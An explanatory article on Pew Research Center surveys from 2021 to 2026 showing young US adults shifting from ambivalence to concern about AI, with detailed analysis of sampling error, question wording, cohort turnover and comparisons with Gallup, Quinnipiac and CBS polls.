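# Young Americans' shift from AI optimism to concern in Pew surveys, 2021–2026

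## What did Pew ask, and how did the answers change?

On August 18, 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, published survey results in which 55% of US adults under 30 said the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Only 11% were more excited than concerned, and roughly a third felt both equally. When Pew first asked the question in 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the new survey was the first in which a majority of young adults were more concerned than excited. It also reports that concern among people aged 30 and older rose mainly between 2021 and 2023, while concern among younger adults kept rising after that.

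The change is notable partly because adults under 30 were the age group least worried about AI in the first few years of Pew's series, and most of them now use AI chatbots. The familiar pattern, in which young people welcome a new technology and older people distrust it, describes them less and less well.

### The panel and the question

Pew describes itself as nonpartisan and takes no positions on policy. Its main funder is its parent organization, The Pew Charitable Trusts. Most of its work on US opinion relies on the American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. People can't volunteer for the panel and must be invited. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew mails invitations to a random sample of home addresses from the Postal Service's master list and asks the adult in each household with the next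 birthday to fill in a survey and then join. Pew pays members a small amount for each survey. Most answer online, and some talk to an interviewer by phone.

A single survey usually goes to only part of the panel. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the survey behind the August results went to 4,069 members, and 3,488 of them answered between June 22 and 28, 2026. Earlier rounds ranged from about 5,000 people in 2025 to more than 11,000 in 2023.

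The people who answer never match the country exactly, so Pew weights the results, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the US population in age, education, race, party affiliation, internet use and several other respects. The results still depend partly on who happened to be sampled. The margin of error is the range around a figure that allows for this chance, at a confidence level of 95%. For all adults in June 2026 it was 1.8 percentage points in either direction, but it is wider for smaller groups. In the notes to a companion report on AI chatbots and health, which drew on the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) put it at 4.7 points for the 569 respondents under 30, so the 55% represents a range of about 50% to 60%. A percentage point is the unit for a difference between two percentages, so a move from 47% to 55% is a rise of 8 points.

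Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes respondents feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew varies the order of the first two answers so that neither always benefits from being listed first, and it keeps the mixed answer last. In each survey, no more than 2% of all adults have left the question unanswered. Unlike the five later versions, the 2021 version included a one-sentence description of AI programs.

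The question records the balance between people's excitement and concern but not the strength of either, and it offers no "neither" or "not sure" option. Someone with great hopes and great fears can therefore end up in the same category as someone who has barely thought about AI. The question also doesn't identify what worries people, but in the first round Pew asked respondents to explain their answers in their own words. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that 19% of adults of all ages who were more concerned than excited named job loss, 16% named privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12% named the loss of human connection and human qualities. In the same group, 8% feared that AI would become too powerful, and 8% that people would misuse it. The excited respondents gave vaguer reasons. The most common, given by 31%, was that AI could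 make important parts of life and society better, and 13% mentioned saved time and greater efficiency.

From the start, people answered "more concerned than excited" because of different worries. A rise in the share giving that answer does not by itself show which of these worries has grown.

### Six surveys, four age groups

Pew has asked the question six times. The table shows the percentage of each age group who answered "more concerned than excited," followed by the figure for all adults. The last column shows the percentage of young adults who answered "more excited than concerned."

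| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All adults | 18–29, more excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 37 | 25 |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 38 | 19 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 52 | 17 |
| August 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 51 | 19 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 50 | 14 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 52 | 11 |

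The columns track age groups, not the same people over time. Someone who was 27 in November 2021 is in the 30-to-49 group in June 2026, and the youngest group includes people who were in middle school then.

Concern among young adults hardly changed between the first two surveys, then rose 13 points, from 29% to 42%, in less than eight months. Over the same months, it rose by 14 to 16 points in every other age group.

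Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* put the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI at 33% in the summer of 2023, up 7 points from December. Concern rose by 16 points in that group, to 47%, and by 19 points among those who had heard only a little, to 58%. The growth of the more aware group does not explain the overall jump, since on those figures a simple shift of people into it would have lowered concern.

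Concern then stopped rising among young adults, as it did among everyone else. In August 2024, 39% of young adults were mainly concerned, down 3 points from a year before, and 19% were mainly excited, up 2 points. Changes that small could easily be chance, so they are weak evidence that young adults had warmed to AI.

Concern among young adults then began a second rise, reaching 47% in June 2025 and 55% in June 2026, 16 points higher than in August 2024. Over the same 22 months, concern rose 4 points among people aged 30 to 49, showed no net change among those 65 and older, and fell 9 points among those aged 50 to 64. Concern had risen across age groups in 2023, but in these surveys the increase since 2024 has been mostly among people under 30.

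The figures for young adults rose unevenly, from 31% in 2021 to 29% in 2022, 42% in 2023, 39% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Leaving out 2022 and 2023 hides the pause and makes the rise look steady, at exactly 8 points per step, even though the first step covers 33 months and the second only ten. Whatever changed young adults' views in 2023 probably changed the rest of the country's too, so factors specific to the young are mainly needed to explain what happened after the summer of 2024.

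The national figure for concern has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since 2023, so it does not show these changes. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reported that concern among all adults was one point lower in June 2025 than the year before, although it had risen 8 points among people under 30. A fall among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, did much to offset the rise among people under 30.

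The age gap in concern also widened, then narrowed. In 2021, the share of people who were mainly concerned was 12 points higher among those 65 and older than among those under 30. The gap grew to 16 points in 2022, 19 in 2023 and 20 in 2024, then shrank to 9 in 2025 and 4 in 2026. Almost all of the narrowing came from rising concern among those under 30, since concern among those 65 and older was 59% in both 2024 and 2026.

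McClain and Park describe concern about AI among young adults as now on par with that of people in their 30s and 40s and of people 65 and up. In 2023, adults under 30 were 17 points less likely than those aged 50 to 64 to be mainly concerned, but in 2026 they were 8 points more likely. That left people aged 50 to 64 as the least concerned age group.

Young adults are still more likely than the oldest adults to be mainly excited, by 11% to 4%, but both figures have fallen since 2021, when they were 25% and 11%. Since 2025, 30-to-49-year-olds have been one percentage point ahead of young adults on this answer. That gap is too small to be meaningful, but it does show that young adults no longer stand out.

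### Were young adults ever optimistic?

Much of the press treated the August results as a loss of optimism. Axios reported the 24-point rise in concern since 2021 under the headline *AI optimism fades among young adults*. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, wrote that the youngest group had gone from "being the most taken with AI's potential" to being among the most skeptical.

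Both are right about the direction of the change, but young adults did not start out mostly excited. In November 2021, 31% were mainly concerned and 25% were mainly excited. Nearly all of the remaining 44% must have felt both equally, since fewer than half a percent of all adults skipped the question that year. A year later, 29% were mainly concerned and 19% mainly excited, with about half feeling both equally. The mainly excited did not outnumber the mainly concerned in any of the six surveys.

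Young adults did differ from other Americans. In each of the first four surveys, they had the smallest share of mainly concerned respondents and the largest share of mainly excited ones. *Carrier Management*'s phrase is therefore accurate as a comparison with other Americans but not as a description of young adults themselves, because even at the peak, three out of four did not call themselves more excited than concerned.

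The data fit a shift from ambivalence to concern better than one from optimism to concern. Among young adults, concern led excitement by 6 points in 2021 and by 44 points in 2026. The mixed answer was the most common one in 2021 and 2022, and was about as common as concern in 2023 and 2024. Concern did not clearly lead the mixed answer until 2025.

It is less clear whether concern grew more at the expense of excitement or of mixed feelings, because the answer depends on the starting year. From 2021, the excited share fell by 14 points and the rest (the mixed answer plus the few who skipped the question) by 10. From 2022, when Pew had adopted its present wording, the excited share fell by 8 points and the rest by 18. So when the wording is the same in both years, most of the decline is in the mixed answer. These are net changes between separate samples, so they can't show how many individuals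 changed their answer.

Some of the early answers may also have been weakly held. In 2022, only a third of young adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI. Kennedy and colleagues found that 62% had by June 2025. Among people 65 and older, the share rose by 13 points, to only 32%. An answer of "equally concerned and excited" expresses a weaker opinion when it comes from someone who has barely followed AI, but Pew's question doesn't separate those answers from better-informed ones.

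Even in 2021, young adults' views of AI depended on how it would be used. They were more likely than people 65 and older to think widespread use of driverless cars would be good for society, but also more likely to think police use of facial recognition was a bad idea. Most of them (63%) said they would be at least somewhat concerned about AI programs that could make important decisions in people's lives, though this was well below the 82% among the oldest group.

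The word "optimism" is also a problem because it means an expectation about how things will turn out, while excitement is a feeling. A person can be excited about a technology and still expect it to end badly. Pew used the narrower term. The full title of Pew Research Center's chart *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* describes "excitement," not optimism, as dropping off.

Pew did ask about outcomes on one subject, health care, and there young adults turned from optimism to pessimism. In both 2022 and 2026, it asked whether using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment would lead to better or worse health for patients. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, report that young adults were optimistic on balance in 2022, when 29% expected worse outcomes. By June 2026, 45% expected worse outcomes and only 31% expected better ones. Adults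 65 and older became more optimistic over the same period. In 2026, 42% of them expected AI to improve patients' health, 8 points more than in 2022, although they remain at least as worried as young adults about AI in daily life.

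## How much of the change is real, and how much could come from the way the survey was done?

The 55% figure is based on 569 respondents. Between 2021 and 2026, Pew also reworded the question, began interviewing some panel members by phone, changed contractors and revised its weighting. In that time, more than a third of the youngest age group turned 30 and left it. Each of these could change the percentages even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

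### Who answered

The June 2026 survey had a response rate of 86%. According to Pew Research Center, 3,362 people answered online and 126 by phone, in English or Spanish. Pew offered each of them between $5 and $20, depending on how hard people like them are to reach.

Of the people Pew invited, 86% responded, but all of them had already agreed to take surveys. NORC, a research organization that runs its own panel, argues in *Response rate transparency in panels* that such a figure is only a "cooperation rate." It wants pollsters to count the people they lost earlier as well. Pew does publish a rate that includes them, the cumulative response rate, which is 3%. Of every 1,000 people Pew tried to recruit, about 120 answered the first survey, and 89 of those agreed to join the panel. About 35 were still active members in June 2026, and about 30 would have answered if Pew had invited them all.

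A rate that low could allow a lot of bias, because the 30 may differ from the other 970 in ways that weighting can't correct, but it doesn't show that the results are biased. Keeter, Hatley and colleagues compared Pew's phone polls, which had a response rate of about 9%, with surveys that reached most of the people they sought in *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*. The two differed by less than 2 points on average on party affiliation. The phone polls were far off on community life, with 46% of their respondents reporting that they worked with neighbors, compared with 8% in the government's survey. People who make time for a pollster seem more likely to make time for others too. Keeter and colleagues concluded that the response rate is an unreliable guide to bias, which depends heavily on the subject.

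Pew ran a similar test of its own panel in 2021. It put the same questions to the American Trends Panel and two other randomly recruited panels, then compared the answers with official records and large government surveys. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 points for all adults and, on a slightly shorter list of questions, 3.6 points for those under 30. All three panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points.

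Random recruitment matters most when surveying young adults. In polls that people sign up for online, the average error was 2.6 points for those 65 and older but 11.2 points for those aged 18 to 29, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*. Much of the difference probably comes from people who click through a survey for the reward and give a false age. In December 2023, *The Economist* published a YouGov poll of volunteers that showed a startling level of Holocaust denial among young adults. Pew found very little when it surveyed its own panel, according to Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*.

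None of these tests covers feelings about AI, because there is no official record of them to check the survey answers against. People who dislike technology may avoid a panel that works mostly online, which would make Pew's figures for concern too low. Weighting by how often people use the internet corrects for some of this, but perhaps not all.

A steady bias would distort the trend much less than the level, because it would affect every survey alike and largely cancel out when one is subtracted from another. The cumulative response rate was 3% every year from 2023 to 2026. A false rise would require the mix of young respondents to have shifted toward worried people in a way that weighting missed, without a similar shift among older respondents. This could happen because the youngest panel members are always recent recruits, so one unusual batch would affect their age group most. It could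 also happen because panels attract civically engaged people, who may follow news about AI more closely and react to it sooner. There is no published evidence of either, and the shift would have to be large.

### What chance can explain

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a margin of error of 4.7 points for young adults. A simple random sample of 569 people would have a margin of 4.1 points. The survey's margin is wider because results become less stable when some respondents are weighted more heavily than others, which Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* calls the design effect.

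Pew Research Center's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) advises against using the word "majority" for any figure within the margin of error of 50%. The published 55% narrowly meets that standard, since subtracting the 4.7-point margin of error leaves 50.3%. But the 55% is rounded, and if the exact figure were 54.5%, it would be within the margin of error of 50%.

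A change between two surveys has a larger margin of error than either survey alone, because both can be off. The margin is smaller than the sum of the two, because the errors sometimes go in the same direction and partly cancel. For separate samples, it is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 761 young adults, with a margin of 4.2 points. Combined with the 2026 margin of 4.7 points, that gives √(4.7² + 4.2²), or about 6.3 points, for the change from 2025 to 2026. The observed rise of 8 points is larger. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a difference of 8 points or more in about one of every 80 pairs of surveys.

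Pew's methodology statements for 2023 and 2024 give no margins of error by age, so the table below uses 4.7 points for young adults in those years. That is probably too wide, since both surveys were larger than the 2026 survey. All figures are the share who were more concerned than excited.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Margin of error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ages 18–29, 2023 to 2024 | −3 | 6.6 |
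| Ages 18–29, 2024 to 2025 | +8 | 6.3 |
| Ages 18–29, 2025 to 2026 | +8 | 6.3 |
| Ages 18–29, 2024 to 2026 | +16 | 6.6 |
| Ages 18–29 minus 30–49, in 2026 | +4 | 5.6 |
| Ages 18–29 minus 50–64, in 2026 | +8 | 5.9 |
| Ages 18–29 minus 65+, in 2026 | −4 | 6.1 |

The dip from 2023 to 2024 is well within the margin of error. It would still be within it if the margin for each year were only 2.2 points, which is smaller than Pew gets for young adults even when it surveys its full panel. In the full-panel survey of May 2026, only 835 of the 9,750 respondents were under 30, and the margin for that group was 4.2 points.

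The rise from 2025 to 2026 exceeds its margin of error, but the true change could be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points. On its own, this would be modest evidence. Six surveys of four age groups give 20 survey-to-survey changes, and at 95% confidence about one of them should exceed its margin by chance even if opinion never moved. The 16-point rise over two years is stronger evidence because it is more than twice its margin and doesn't depend on the 2025 survey. Pew's guide to the margin of error makes the same point about election polls, where two polls are almost always too few to establish a change but a steady movement across several can be convincing.

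It is harder to establish that young adults changed differently from everyone else, because this means comparing two changes, which combines the errors of four estimates. Between 2025 and 2026, concern rose by 8 points among young adults and by 3 points among people aged 30 to 49. The 5-point difference is smaller than its margin of error of about 7.5 points, so one year's data isn't enough to conclude that concern rose faster among young adults than among people in their 30s and 40s. Over two years the difference is 12 points, with a margin of about 8, so it is probably real.

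The formula assumes that each survey drew a separate set of people, which isn't quite true. Pew samples from the same panel every time, and the panel has so few young members that Pew has to survey them often. In June 2026, 569 of them responded, when only 835 had answered the full-panel survey a few weeks earlier. Many of the 569 had probably answered in June 2025 as well. This overlap makes the comparison more reliable, because a person who is unusually worried about AI one year is likely to be unusually worried the next, so sampling errors partly cancel when the two years are compared. The size of the improvement depends on the correlation between the two results. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would reduce the margin from 6.3 points to 5.3.

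### Changes in the survey itself

These calculations cover only one source of error. Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). The margin of error doesn't account for changes to a question or to the way people are interviewed, and Pew's series has had both.

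After the first survey in 2021, Pew removed the question's explanation of AI, which had given "recognizing speech or pictures" as examples, and shortened "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence (AI)." Concern barely moved in any age group between the first two surveys, but excitement fell by 6 points among young adults. The new wording may have contributed to that drop, so comparisons of excitement that begin in 2021 are less reliable than comparisons of concern.

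The explanation of AI also didn't disappear altogether. In Pew Research Center's results file for 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025), the question listed just before this one asks how much people have heard about AI and opens with the same explanation, so respondents that year had probably just read it. The 2026 file lists the excitement question first but leaves out other parts of the survey, so the same question may or may not have come before it. Earlier questions often affect the answers to later ones, as Keeter and colleagues note. But if people became warier because they hadn't been told that AI recognizes speech and pictures, the effect should have appeared at every age. Instead, concern among people aged 50 to 64 was 5 points lower in 2026 than in 2025.

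Until mid-2024, panel members answered only online, and Pew lent tablets to those without internet at home. Since then, some have answered by phone, and the company SSRS has carried out the surveys. Ipsos managed the panel in 2023, according to Pew Research Center. Both changes came between the August 2023 and August 2024 surveys, when concern fell by 1 to 3 points in every age group. Pew Research Center reports that 215 of the 5,410 interviews in August 2024, or 4%, were by phone, and the share was about the same in the next two surveys. Young adults' second rise in concern came entirely after both changes.

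Pew also ran the surveys at different times of year, the first two in November and December and the other four between June and August. Students are mostly in class in late autumn and out of it in summer, so the season might affect young adults' answers more than other people's. If so, it could have distorted the comparison between 2022 and 2023, but concern jumped by about the same amount in every age group that year. The second rise appears between summer surveys, and the last two were held at nearly the same time of year, with dates only two weeks apart.

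A passing mood is harder to rule out. McClain and Park mention that young people's skepticism about AI had made headlines in the months before they published the June results. But young adults were already more negative than older adults in a February 2026 survey that asked about AI's impact over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026).

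A change in how Pew weighted its samples could in theory have shifted the results for young adults alone. In August 2024, Pew weighted by age and by party affiliation, but not by the two in combination. The sample could therefore have had the right share of Democrats overall but too many or too few among young adults. By June 2025, Pew was weighting by party within each age group, and also by how people had voted in 2024. If the new method changed the political makeup of the youngest group, it could also have changed that group's measured views of AI.

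The new weights are unlikely to have had a large effect. If they moved a tenth of young adults from one party to the other, which would be a big correction, and the two parties' young supporters differed by 10 points in their concern about AI, the result for the age group would shift by 1 point. The parties would have to differ by 80 points for the same correction to produce the whole 8-point rise from 2024 to 2025. Concern among young adults also rose by another 8 points from 2025 to 2026, even though Pew used the same list of weighting variables in both years.

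### People growing into the age group

The membership of the youngest group also changed between August 2024 and June 2026. If the newcomers were far more worried about AI than the people they replaced, concern in the group would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

Turnover in the 18-to-29 age group can't explain all of the rise in concern from 39% in 2024 to 55%. The group covers 12 single years of age, and roughly two of them turned over between the two surveys. If every newcomer were concerned and the people who stayed were still 39% concerned, the total would be about 49% (ten-twelfths of 39% is 32.5%, and two-twelfths of 100% is 16.7%). Some of the people who stayed must therefore have become more concerned.

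That calculation assumes that the people who left were typical of the group. If they were less worried than the rest, those who stayed would have started above 39%. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. The change that replacement can cause equals the share of the group replaced multiplied by the gap in concern between those who arrived and those who left. With two-twelfths replaced, a 16-point rise would require a 96-point gap, meaning that nearly everyone who arrived was mainly concerned and almost no one who left was. The surveys were a little over 22 months apart, so the replaced share was slightly smaller and the required gap would be more than 100 points, which is impossible.

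Because of sampling error, the true rise may have been as small as 9 or 10 points. A gap of about 60 points between 18- and 19-year-olds and people ten years older would then be enough to produce it, but a gap that large is still hard to believe.

Replacement can explain more over the whole series. Between November 2021 and June 2026, almost 39% of the age group turned over. If newcomers were 20 points more concerned than the people they replaced, replacement would account for nearly 8 points of the 24-point rise in concern. A gap that large is plausible, but Pew's published figures for the age group as a whole can't confirm it or rule it out. Testing it would require separate figures for narrower age bands among the youngest adults, or following the same panel members from one survey to the next.

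### One answer for two feelings

If most of the rise reflects people changing their answers, it is still unclear whether their concern grew or their excitement fell, because Pew's question records only the balance between the two. For example, a student who would have rated both feelings at 6 out of 10 in 2024 would have chosen "equally concerned and excited." She would switch to "more concerned than excited" if her concern rose to 8, but also if her excitement dropped to 4 and her concern stayed the same. Pew would count her the same way whether she had become more afraid of AI or had become bored or disappointed with it.

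The other answers narrow this down only a little. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of young adults who were mainly excited fell by 8 points, from 19% to 11%. The remainder, nearly all of whom were equally excited and concerned, also fell by 8 points, from 42% to 34%. Fading excitement, growing worry or any mixture of the two could have produced these totals.

This kind of question can also make a small change in feeling look large. In 2022, about half of young adults placed themselves in the middle, with their feelings evenly balanced. If many of them cooled even slightly toward AI, a large number could move into the "more concerned" group. A rise from 29% to 55% means that many more young adults now lean toward concern, but not that the average young adult is almost twice as worried.

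Measuring excitement and concern separately requires a question about each, as in some other polls. Pew came close in June 2025, when it asked people to rate the benefits of AI for society and, separately, its risks. Among adults of all ages, 57% rated the risks as high or very high, and 25% rated the benefits that highly. These ratings are judgments about society rather than feelings, and a single round of answers cannot show which of the two had been changing.

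## Do other surveys find the same shift?

A survey series that Gallup runs with Bentley University also shows young adults turning against AI after 2024. Gallup uses its own panel and asks a different question, so a quirk in Pew's panel or wording is unlikely to explain both results. Other polls match Pew's findings less closely. Quinnipiac University found young adults about as concerned as everyone else in March 2026, and polls differ on whether young adults are more or less likely than older adults to expect AI to cut jobs.

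### The Bentley-Gallup survey

Gallup and Bentley University run an annual survey of Americans on the role of business in society. Every year since 2023, they have asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 now say it does more harm than good. The table shows the percentage of that age group who gave this answer, next to the percentage who told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

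| Ages 18–29 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bentley-Gallup: more harm than good | 30 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |

Both rows dip by 3 points in 2024, then rise by at least 8 points in each of the next two years. Gallup's figures are lower throughout, probably because more people choose its middle answer. A person can feel uneasy about AI and still judge that its harms and benefits are about even. In 2026, 52% of all adults told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while Pew Research Center found 37% equally concerned and excited. In both surveys, 9% gave the positive answer.

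Gallup recruits its panel through random phone calls and random samples of addresses and does not accept volunteers, according to Bentley University's *New Bentley-Gallup report shows public desire businesses speak out hits new low* (2024). The survey had 5,458 respondents in 2023 (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report*) and 5,835 in 2024, who answered online. It had 3,007 in 2025 (Axios, *Americans now support corporate activism again*, 2025) and 3,270 in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The last three surveys all fell between April 29 and May 12, so the time of year can't explain the changes between them.

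For all adults, the margin of error was 2.1 points in 2024, according to Bentley University's *Public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low*, and 2.8 points in 2025. The margin was larger for young adults. If they made up a fifth of respondents and weighting affected them the same way as everyone else, it was about 5 points in 2024 and 6 points in each of the next two years. On those assumptions, the 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 slightly exceeds its margin of about 9 points, and the 20-point rise since 2024 is more than twice its margin of about 8. Survey panels tend to have too few young people, so the real margins may be wider, but the two-year rise is large enough to exceed a much wider margin. The dip in 2024 is too small to count as a change. Averaging it with Pew's identical dip would still leave a margin of 4 or 5 points.

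Young adults also went from being less negative about AI than the country as a whole to being more negative. In 2023, 30% of them thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. The figures were 36% and 31% in 2025, and 47% and 39% in 2026. About a fifth of US adults are under 30, which puts the estimated figure for everyone older at about 42% in 2023, 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, then, older Americans became much less negative about AI while young adults became more negative. In Pew's surveys over the same period, concern also rose among young adults and fell among people 50 and older. But young adults started so far below those older groups that they were still less concerned in 2025.

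The Bentley-Gallup results make it much less plausible that Pew got its results because it happened to recruit an unusually worried batch of young panel members, since Gallup would have had to do the same at about the same time. They do less to rule out a bias that both panels share, such as an excess of young people who follow the news closely and soured on AI first.

The same survey found that the share of young adults who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, trust fell by only 4 points, to 27%, and remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) states that distrust was higher among young adults than in any other age group. In the report, Marco Marabelli, a professor of information systems at Bentley,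 suggests that young people fear companies will use AI instead of hiring them, and that they care more than older people about the electricity and water data centers use. The trust question didn't measure reasons, so his explanation goes beyond its results.

Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) found that young adults were also the most critical of AI in advertising. Their distrust of companies may affect their answers to the broader question about harm and good, because a survey about business can lead people to think of AI as something companies do. Pew asks about "daily life" instead. The two surveys still moved together, which suggests that the trend does not depend much on whether a survey is about business or daily life.

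### Concern and excitement, asked separately

Gallup's question, like Pew's, measures only the balance of opinion, so it can't separate growing worry from fading hope. Quinnipiac University's national poll asked about concern and excitement separately. Interviewers phoned 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23, 2026, dialing landline and cell phone numbers at random. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results by generation and defines Gen Z as people born from 1997 to 2008. The Gen Z adults were 18 to 29 at the time, though most 29-year-olds counted as millennials. This age range is so close to that of Pew's youngest group that the difference can't explain much of any gap between their results.

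The table shows the percentage of each generation who gave each answer. "Concerned" and "excited" combine "very" and "somewhat."

| Generation | Very concerned | Concerned | Excited | More harm than good in daily life | Fewer jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gen Z (1997–2008) | 35 | 78 | 35 | 55 | 81 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 39 | 81 | 41 | 52 | 71 |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 36 | 79 | 36 | 57 | 67 |
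| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 39 | 82 | 34 | 58 | 66 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 31 | 72 | 20 | 48 | 57 |

Gen Z's level of concern wasn't clearly different from that of other generations. The share of Gen Z who were very concerned was 4 points lower than among millennials and baby boomers, but that is well within the margin of error for a group of Gen Z's size. The margin was 3.3 points for the whole sample, and for Gen Z alone it would be about 7 points if they made up a fifth of the respondents, and more if they made up less.

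This conflicts with Pew's results less than it seems to. In Pew's June survey, young adults were only 3 points above the national figure, but they used to be far below it. Quinnipiac's results are consistent with young adults having caught up with their elders, but can't confirm it, because Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figures for the two questions.

The share of young adults who are more concerned than excited (55%) can exceed the share of Gen Z who are very concerned (35%) because Pew's category also includes people who are only mildly concerned. In Quinnipiac's poll, 78% of Gen Z were at least somewhat concerned and 63% were "not so excited" or "not excited at all." Those shares add up to 141%, so at least 41% of Gen Z must have given both answers. Most of these people would presumably have told Pew that they were more concerned than excited, even if they were only somewhat concerned.

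Gen Z's lack of excitement was also mild. Of all the generations, it had the largest share who were "not so excited" (37%) and the smallest who were "not excited at all" (26%). But only 4% of Gen Z were very excited, compared with 12% of millennials, the next-oldest generation. The samples are too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but Pew's data also show that young adults are no longer more excited than people in their 30s and 40s.

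Gen Z differed more from other generations when Quinnipiac asked about particular uses of AI. It opposed the military using AI to select targets by 69% to 24%, compared with 51% to 36% among all adults. It also opposed military surveillance with AI by 58% to 36%, while all adults were evenly split. Answers to a general question about concern combine views on uses like these with views on others that bother young people less, so two polls can produce different results for young people depending on which uses respondents have in mind.

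### Who expects AI to cut jobs?

In all of these polls, most young adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the results differ on how young adults compare with other people. The figures below are from 2026.

| Poll | Period asked about | Youngest adults (%) | Comparison (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac, March | None given | 81 | 57 to 71 in older generations |
| Bentley-Gallup, May | 10 years | 75 | 79 among all adults |
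| Pew, June | 20 years | 73 | 74 at 30–49, 72 at 50–64, 63 at 65+ |

CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults from May 13 to 15, a few days after Gallup finished. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that majorities of both younger and older people expected AI to take away jobs, but younger people "relatively less so." This result agrees with Gallup's but not with Quinnipiac's, which found Gen Z 10 points more pessimistic than the next generation.

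The wording accounts for some of the differences. Pew offers "not sure" as an answer, while Quinnipiac's interviewers read out only a decrease, an increase or not much difference. People who would have told Pew they were unsure had to pick one of those answers or volunteer that they didn't know. This tends to raise all of Quinnipiac's percentages, but it would explain Gen Z's greater pessimism only if unsure young people were especially likely to pick the pessimistic answer.

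The way pollsters recruit young people probably matters more. Quinnipiac interviews people by phone, and the few young people who agree to talk may not be typical. YouGov surveys people who sign up to take polls, a kind of sample that performed badly with young adults in Pew's tests. When a large majority holds one opinion, careless answers pull its share down. If careless answers are most common in the youngest group, young adults will look less pessimistic than they are, which is consistent with CBS's result.

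CBS suggests another reason, that younger people are more familiar with AI, but Quinnipiac's results make that doubtful as a general explanation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 64% of Gen Z said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 45% of all adults, yet Gen Z was the generation most pessimistic about jobs.

The polls' results are more alike on how opinion has changed. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share of young adults who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, or 13 points, compared with 6 points for all adults. Over the same year, the share who expected more jobs fell from 14% to 5%, close to the 6% of all adults reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew Research Center found that the share of young adults expecting fewer jobs rose 12 points between 2024 and 2026, from 61%, while no older group's share rose more than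 8 points. In both organizations' surveys, young adults had been less pessimistic than other adults and the gap narrowed, though the 2026 results differ slightly on whether it closed completely.

The generations rank differently again when asked about their own jobs. Among employed members of Gen Z, 26% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 34% of employed millennials and 35% of employed baby boomers. These groups are smaller still, so the differences are uncertain, but Gen Z no longer had the lead it held on the general question. Headlines comparing young people's fears for jobs with their elders' therefore depend heavily on which question the pollster chose.

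### Have older adults soured too?

That concern has stopped rising among older Americans is less certain than that it has risen among the young. Pew's figure for concern among all adults rose only from 50% to 52% between June 2025 and June 2026. Over almost the same year, the Bentley-Gallup survey found an 8-point rise in the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good. Young adults account for only about 2 of those points, so the share among people aged 30 and older must have risen by roughly 7 points.

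Quinnipiac found a bigger change. The share of adults who expected AI to be mostly harmful in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Even a 30-point rise among Gen Z would account for only about 6 of those 11 points.

Some of Quinnipiac's rise reflects people making up their minds. The share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good fell only from 38% to 34%. Pew's question has no option for people without an opinion, so nearly all of them had already picked one of its three answers. Pew's question could also miss growing worry among people who were already more concerned than excited. For example, a 60-year-old who was more concerned than excited in 2025 could have thought then that AI's harms and benefits were about equal, and decided by 2026 that the harms were greater. Gallup would record that change, but the person's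 answer to Pew would stay the same.

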